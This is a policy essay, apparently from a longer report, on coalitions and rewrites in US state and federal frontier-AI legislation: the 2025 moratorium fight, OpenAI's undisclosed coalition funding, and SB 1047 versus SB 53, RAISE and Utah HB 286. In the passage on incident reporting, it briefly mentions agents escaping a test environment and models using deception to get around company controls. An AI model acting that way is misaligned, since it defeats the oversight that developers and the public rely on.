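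Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass the moratorium, had to make it look like a budget measure, because Senate rules bar most other provisions from a budget bill. He therefore tied it to federal money for AI and broadband, which backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents now had an argument that senators could accept without having any opinion about AI risk. They warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, and not just of the $500 million set aside for AI.

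Cruz then offered part of the coalition a separate deal. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The exemptions covered child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law championed by Nashville's country music industry that restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. If the children's groups and the musicians had accepted, the other opponents would have lost two of their most popular allies. But advocates argued that a loophole would still endanger both protections. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

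Conservatives probably had the most influence on Blackburn. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* describes a day of furious attacks from the populist right, mainly Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis. *Senators reject 10 year ban on state level AI regulation* reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, also fought the moratorium hard. Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

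The Senate passed the amendment removing Cruz's provision by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the coalition's strength. Republicans held 53 seats, so if the Democrats stayed united, the amendment needed only four Republican votes to pass. Once Cruz knew he had lost, he voted for it himself. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted against it, did so after four in the morning and may have made a mistake.

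### How much credit AI safety groups can claim

Axios named no AI safety group in its account of who defeated the moratorium. Such groups may still have worked against it, since reporters seldom mention the people who brief aides or draft other people's letters. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit that started in 2025, publicly opposed the moratorium. It also ran a six-figure advertising campaign about advanced AI, with different messages for different political audiences. Tailoring messages this way isn't evasive as long as the group tells every audience the same thing about its funders.

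Even so, safety groups probably made only a small difference. They had nothing comparable to Bannon's audience or Nashville's music industry. With 17 Republican governors opposed, the moratorium would have been in serious trouble even if no safety group had campaigned against it.

Other organisations can make stronger claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) said its members had called their senators. Demand Progress, a progressive group, says it led a coalition against bans on state AI laws. The Economic Security Project, whose California arm had sponsored SB 1047, was prominent enough for Axios to quote. It is therefore the clearest link between the two campaigns, and it did not come out of effective altruism.

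Cruz explained his defeat by saying that "outside interests" had opposed the deal. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, those he blamed included China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and transgender groups. He was looking for unpopular people to blame, and he apparently didn't think of effective altruists. The label would have made little sense, because his opponents included evangelicals, Teamsters and Republican governors.

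The campaign is some of the best evidence that a broad coalition can keep the "effective altruist" label out of a fight. But safety groups played a small part in it, and officials used the label again when they turned their attention to those groups directly. Sriram Krishnan complained about the "EA" lobby only three and a half months after the vote.

### OpenAI's undisclosed coalition

A coalition can also hide who is behind a campaign, as OpenAI showed in California. In January 2026 the company and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot measures on children and AI into one. Explaining the appeal of the partnership, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*).

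In March several other child safety advocates and the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules. By then the sponsors had put the measure on hold and were negotiating with the legislature instead. A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, was asking child safety organisations to endorse a list of policy priorities.

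Several of those organisations didn't know that OpenAI was behind the request. Their leaders told the San Francisco Standard they had thought it came from an independent group, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. The company had pledged $10 million to promote the ballot measure, but the coalition left OpenAI's name out of outreach messages and website marketing, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join.

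The Standard called the policy priorities vague but fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left were probably reacting to the sponsor and the concealment rather than to the proposals. OpenAI's reputation made things worse, since child safety advocates had just been fighting its ballot measure. A safety group that hid a grant from Coefficient Giving might cause less anger, but it would still have to explain to a parents' organisation why its members had learned about the grant from a reporter.

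Hiding OpenAI's funding misled some of the press for a while. According to a summary by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as if the company had signed up to an existing group. If the outreach email had opened by saying that OpenAI paid for the coalition, fewer groups would have endorsed the priorities, but those that did would have had no reason to resign.

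A coalition partner that openly takes AI company money can still criticise AI companies. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute. In October 2026 it tested ChatGPT for Teens and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Advocates whose partners take such funding would benefit from having an example like this ready.

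### Conflicts over goals

Critics who focus on present harms, such as biased hiring software, have long complained that AI safety groups draw attention away from those harms. The fight over SB 1047 softened some of this hostility. Nathan Robinson, who edits the socialist magazine Current Affairs, wrote that he had changed some of his opinions about AI, and Jacobin described the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". Astral Codex Ten suggests that socialists sincerely believed safety advocates were stooges of the technology companies until they saw the advocates fight those companies over the bill.

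The Jacobin article is weaker evidence than it seems because its author, Garrison Lovely, is an effective altruist, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. By 2026, Jacobin was accusing the movement of mostly funding itself. The magazine's readers may well support the next AI safety bill, but having a shared enemy has not made its coverage of effective altruism more favourable.

Unions are harder to ally with because they want things that many safety advocates don't. After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and disinformation researchers. Such a bill would attract more organisations but would probably lose the support of Elon Musk, whose backing for SB 1047 was useful because nobody could call him an enemy of technology. Ball would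 presumably also stop describing the safety movement as a long-term friend of technological progress.

Astral Codex Ten replied to Ball that safety advocates should compare his deal with the one the socialists offered and take the better one. This is sensible as long as they consider what they would give up under each. They had already weakened SB 1047 to satisfy the industry, which fought it anyway, so Ball's proposal to try again with smaller bills seemed to offer them little.

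Conservatives and civil rights groups could work together against the moratorium because neither had to accept the other's AI rules. Writing a bill together would be much harder. The NAACP has obvious reasons to want protections against discriminatory software, and some of Blackburn's allies would call those protections woke AI. Blackburn's opposition was also conditional. She said that Congress couldn't block state laws "until" it had passed national protections for children and privacy, so she might support a federal law that overrides state ones (preemption) if it came with those protections.

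### Preemption returns with something to offer

In December 2025, after the Senate vote, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, but six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

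This was a more serious threat to the coalition than Cruz's 2025 moratorium, which gave safety groups nothing and therefore no reason to break with their partners. Many safety groups have wanted regular audits of the leading developers for years, but audits would do much less for a union that cares about layoffs or a parents' group that cares about chatbots.

The bipartisan draft to preempt state AI laws for three years didn't at first divide safety advocates from unions and consumer groups. Unions and consumer advocates objected to it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also criticised it, but for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That objection leaves room for a deal because stronger audits would answer it, but the unions and consumer groups would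 still lose state laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and was still arguing in late November that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws. A safety group that works with EPIC should tell it now which federal bill, if any, it would accept in exchange for giving up those laws. If EPIC first learns this from a press release on the day of a deal, it will have good reason to think that the safety group had only been using its cause.

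## Rewriting bills around transparency and child safety

Opponents can still call a frontier AI bill an effective altruist project when it has broad support, so sponsors sometimes rewrite the bill. They can change how they describe it, what it requires companies to do, or both. Critics who object to the bill's text have a reason to drop an objection only if those requirements change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was described in terms that didn't match its duties. Despite its title, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 has no duty to educate anyone. It has no provisions about children either, yet its Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), greeted the vote by asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" He stated the bill's purpose openly in the heading of the same press release, which describes safety plans to prevent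 "widespread harm and destruction". But a parent who heard only the question could have expected a law about chatbots and teenagers.

A rewrite changes a bill's substance only if a company's lawyer would give different advice under the new text, regardless of changes to the title, opening findings or press release. If the advice would be the same, the sponsors have changed only the description, and an opponent who notices can fairly call the rewrite evasive.

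### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, which differ in substance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 29 September 2024. He signed the second, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
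| Threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same number of operations, but the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own plan |
| Release of a model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
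| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down promptly | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

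The biggest change is who decides what counts as safe enough. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care that its model didn't pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. A court would have judged whether the care was reasonable, partly by comparing the company's safety plan with its competitors'. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk and how it protects its models from theft. The company must then follow what it wrote, but the law sets no standard for any of the ten.

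Suppose a model helps a terrorist group make a nerve agent that kills 200 people. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have argued that the company should have tested for this, and asked a court for damages as well as a penalty. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its own plan, made misleading statements, or failed to publish or report something. A company that wrote a weak plan and followed it would not have violated the act, though victims could still sue for negligence.

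The penalties also shrank. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan. But SB 1047's larger penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a company for not publishing its plan, before any harm occurs.

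Incident reporting became narrower as well as slower. SB 1047 covered near misses, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. If agents escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and did no serious harm, their developer would have to report it only if a model had used deception to get around the company's controls and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

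SB 53 does include some requirements that SB 1047 didn't. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before releasing it. Still, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (September 2025) fairly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

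### Why California's bill changed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He didn't mention effective altruism.

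The governor also rejected much of what the label implies about AI safety advocates. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". These statements suggest he did not regard catastrophic risk as one movement's delusion.

A veto message contains only the reasons a governor is willing to publish, so it can't rule out that the label influenced him in private. It is also a poor guide to what he would sign, because SB 53 met neither of Newsom's objections. The bill still focuses on the largest models, and the added revenue test limits its main duties to fewer developers. It doesn't address where people use a model any more than SB 1047 did. The blogger thezvi, who supported SB 1047, thought a focus on use was a mistake because nobody can enforce limits on what people do with a dangerous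 model once they have it. Newsom still signed SB 53, so the lighter duties and the new source of the bill's ideas probably changed his mind.

Those ideas came from a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure of risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener could now cite experts whom the governor had appointed. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had ties to effective altruist funding, had sponsored SB 1047 but did not sponsor SB 53.

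The experts' advice explains SB 53's turn to transparency, but not all of the cuts to the bill. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. It cited the working group's advice on using outside assessors. By September the bill no longer included the audits. According to the committee's later analysis, this and other cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". The sponsors had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

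Some of these cuts went against the expert working group's advice. The group had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build powerful models. Industry pressure explains the September cuts better than the group's report does.

Industry pressure is also a more obvious explanation for the veto than the effective altruist label. The Los Angeles Times headlined its story *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) named OpenAI among the opponents. Some critics of SB 1047 brought up its sponsors' effective altruist funding, but Newsom had plenty of reason to listen to his state's richest industry whether or not he had heard that criticism.

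Several companies and trade groups softened their positions as legislators reduced the proposed requirements. Anthropic supported SB 53, preferring its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his changes so far but said they would oppose the bill unless he amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it outright.

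The trade groups objected only to the bill's text in their joint letter, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models. Sponsors who exempt start-ups to show that they aren't protecting big companies can expect this complaint.

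The letter could have attacked the bill's supporters instead. The committee's list of supporters included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI for Animals, which a critic could have linked to effective altruism, as well as the service workers' union SEIU and the University of California.

White House officials were still hostile about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, when David Sacks attacked Anthropic and Sriram Krishnan complained about the "EA" lobby. Sacks's claim that state rules were hurting start-ups doesn't fit SB 53 well, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish little more than basic facts about its model, and only if it has trained an enormous one. But Sacks was attacking state regulation in general, so no exemption in one state's bill could have satisfied him. Narrowing the bill helped with opponents who disliked particular duties,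 but not with people who didn't want states to regulate AI at all.

### New York moves towards California's law

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047. It would have required yearly independent audits and protected employees who reported serious dangers. It would also have capped penalties at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones.

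The version the New York State Senate passed that June already omitted the audits and the section on employees. It replaced the percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training, the limit for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. The bill still banned companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

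Even legislative staff lost track of these changes. The California committee's September analysis of SB 53 credited the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections that the New York legislature had dropped before passing the bill. An advocate who repeated this to a union or a reporter would have misstated the bill's main duties, so the latest printed version is worth checking before each meeting.

Alex Bores sponsored the act in the Assembly and was running for Congress when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memo, in which she objected to the drafting because the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January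 2027.

The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. California's framework has no counterpart to the ban on deploying an unreasonably dangerous model. In return, Bores and other supporters gained an answer to the complaint about a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws, which Leading the Future's affiliate had used against him.

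New York's law still differs from California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that companies will send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services instead of to the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to write and enforce rules as broad, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the remaining differences from California's law "a marked departure". SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power to add detail. Advocates who lost the deployment ban may therefore get some of what they wanted through New York's rules, if the office is strict.

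### Utah adds a child protection plan

In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, which changed the duties as well as the description. The bill borrowed heavily from SB 53, with the same threshold for computing power, the same $500 million revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would have required large developers to publish a "public safety plan" for those risks.

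Those whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to be used by minors would also have had to publish a "child protection plan". The plan would have had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk of its chatbot treating a child in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The company would have had 15 days to report an incident of that kind. Breaking either set of rules could have cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

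HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 in places. Developers had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) even if nobody got hurt, and they had to report a loss of control if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The whistleblower section covered anyone who did paid work for a frontier developer.

A House committee backed the bill unanimously. Then, on 12 February 2026, the White House sent Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the state Senate, a memo opposing it. The one-sentence memo, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill. Utah News Dispatch reported that the House had put it on hold and that it could stay there for the rest of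 the session. PYMNTS concluded that the memo had had its intended effect.

The child safety provisions should have helped the bill, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had seemed to spare state laws on child safety. Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) pointed out the tension between the order and the administration's opposition to the bill, and an opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its compromise with Republican states. The administration could have replied that a promise to leave child safety laws alone didn't cover other provisions attached to them, but it didn't. By calling the bill unfixable, it also discouraged anyone from offering to remove those other provisions.

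The memo doesn't mention effective altruism either, although opponents could have found a link. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who endorsed HB 286, is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the former OpenAI directors with ties to the movement. WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* lists another hostile piece, titled "Government Overreach in AI Development". Utah's case therefore can't show whether adding child protection weakens the label, but it does show that a bill with a Republican sponsor and a child protection plan can stall without anyone needing the label.

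Some conservatives defended HB 286. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) called the bill "measured" and noted that it created no new agency and gave private citizens no new right to sue. The Examiner had previously published articles on effective altruist funding for Horizon's congressional fellows and Tarbell's reporters. Opinion writers don't speak for a newsroom, but the piece suggests that readers who dislike effective altruism could hear a case for the bill that was unrelated to the movement.

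### Is child safety a pretext?

A sceptic could say that HB 286 was a catastrophic risk bill with child protection added to make it hard to vote against. Few legislators want to explain why they opposed a child protection plan, and many more parents worry about chatbots than about nerve agents.

The best evidence for this is HB 286's thresholds. The child protection plan applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and had at least $500 million in revenue. Those tests are reasonable if the danger is a model that can help build weapons, but they make little sense for a chatbot that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to hurt himself, since a small company can build one with a modest model. A sponsor who began with children would probably have based the threshold on how many children use a product. HB 286 would have left out many companion apps, however many teenagers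 used them.

The case for putting both subjects in one bill is that in both, a company can know about a danger that the public doesn't. California's working group compared this to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about smoking and cancer. A developer's tests might show that its model gives useful advice on making a virus, or that its chatbot responds badly to suicidal teenagers. In either case it helps if the company has to publish what it found, the state hears about serious incidents, and employees can report a cover-up without losing their jobs. The companies that build the largest models also run some of the most popular chatbots, so a single office could handle both kinds of report.

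This argument justifies a joint bill, but not limiting the child protection plan to the largest developers. Fiefia could have answered the objection by applying that plan to every chatbot with a million monthly users, whoever made the model, and keeping the computing threshold for the public safety plan. A small company with that many users might complain about the paperwork, but it would struggle to argue that the bill wasn't about children.

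Child safety is less likely to be a pretext in a joint bill if the child safety provisions would work as a law on their own and the sponsors openly say that they have both aims.

HB 286 does fairly well on both. Without the public safety plan, it would still have had its own definition of harm to children, a plan to prevent it, incident reports and fines, though these would have applied to too few companies. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, an announcement printed by Utah Policy, gave "risks to children and to public safety" as the bill's subjects and said that both AI experts and child safety groups had helped to write it. It also said that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, though that doesn't show which part they supported.

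Fiefia also proposed a separate child safety bill, described in KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*, which would let the state's commerce department restrict chatbots that show young users explicit content or encourage self-harm. He had met parents whose children had become deeply attached to chatbots. In one case, a chatbot had talked the child through suicide. Fiefia would have had less reason to propose this bill if he were only using child safety as cover for another cause.

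But joining the two subjects can also make child safety rules harder to pass. A separate Companion Chatbot Safety Act was still moving quickly when HB 286 had stalled, according to Utah News Dispatch. Cullimore thought the Senate would probably support the separate bill because it focused on consumer protection, like Utah's social media laws. The White House didn't say which part of HB 286 it disliked, but the contrast suggests that the rules for frontier developers put the child protection plan at risk. A parents' group should know this before agreeing to a joint bill and have a stand-alone version ready.

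SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no duties about children, so the question about deleting the rest doesn't apply to them. Advocates can still mislead people about what these bills do. Someone who asks a parents' association to support SB 53 should say that it deals with disasters and won't change how a chatbot talks to members' children. The association may well support it anyway, as several did.

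### What the narrower bills gave up

The most important power lost in the rewriting was the power to stop a release. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would both have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company can publish an assessment that finds a serious risk, follow its own plan and still release the model. Publicity or fear of a lawsuit might stop the company, but the act doesn't prohibit the release.

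California also gave up most of its ways of checking what companies report. An auditor could have read the unredacted documents and told the state whether a company was following its plan. Without one, the attorney general depends on the company's own reports and on whistleblowers, whose protections the September cuts also limited. SB 53's special protections exclude contractors, including the outside testers companies hire to find flaws by attacking their models, even though those testers may be the first to notice a problem. Employees outside the safety teams can still use California's ordinary whistleblower law, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

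The final version of SB 53 makes the law's scope harder to update than earlier proposals did. SB 1047 required an agency to revise the computing threshold every year, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. The final act only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could one day be as dangerous as those above the threshold. Its developer would have no duties under the act until the legislature changed the law.

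The shutdown rules disappeared in two steps. SB 1047 would have required developers, and the cloud companies that rented them computing power, to be able to switch models off. Under the July 2025 amendments to SB 53, developers would only have had to disclose whether they could do so, and the final act doesn't require even that. This cut is harder to defend than the loss of audits, because disclosure would have cost a company almost nothing.

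The sponsors still had good reason to accept these losses. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so California's alternative to SB 53 was probably no law at all. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls SB 53 the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law gives the public and the state information that companies had previously shared only voluntarily.

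But Newsom also offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Utah borrowed from it. So a duty that sponsors drop to win votes in one state can be missing from the next state's bill before anyone there has objected to it, and advocates then have to get it restored. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) reports that a New York senator's bill on third-party checks of AI developers went to committee on 15 May 2026. That was about a year after the RAISE Act lost its audits. Opponents can cite such a bill as proof that transparency was only the first step. Advocates have a good answer if they said publicly, when they accepted the narrower bill, that they still wanted audits.

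Before making a cut, sponsors should also find out whether it will win over any opponents. When the California committee met in September 2025, after amendments had removed the audits and reduced the maximum penalty by 90%, the main trade groups were still asking for more changes. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions since the latest amendments. A sponsor can avoid that uncertainty by asking an opponent to state in writing which cut would end its opposition, and by keeping the provision if no cut would.
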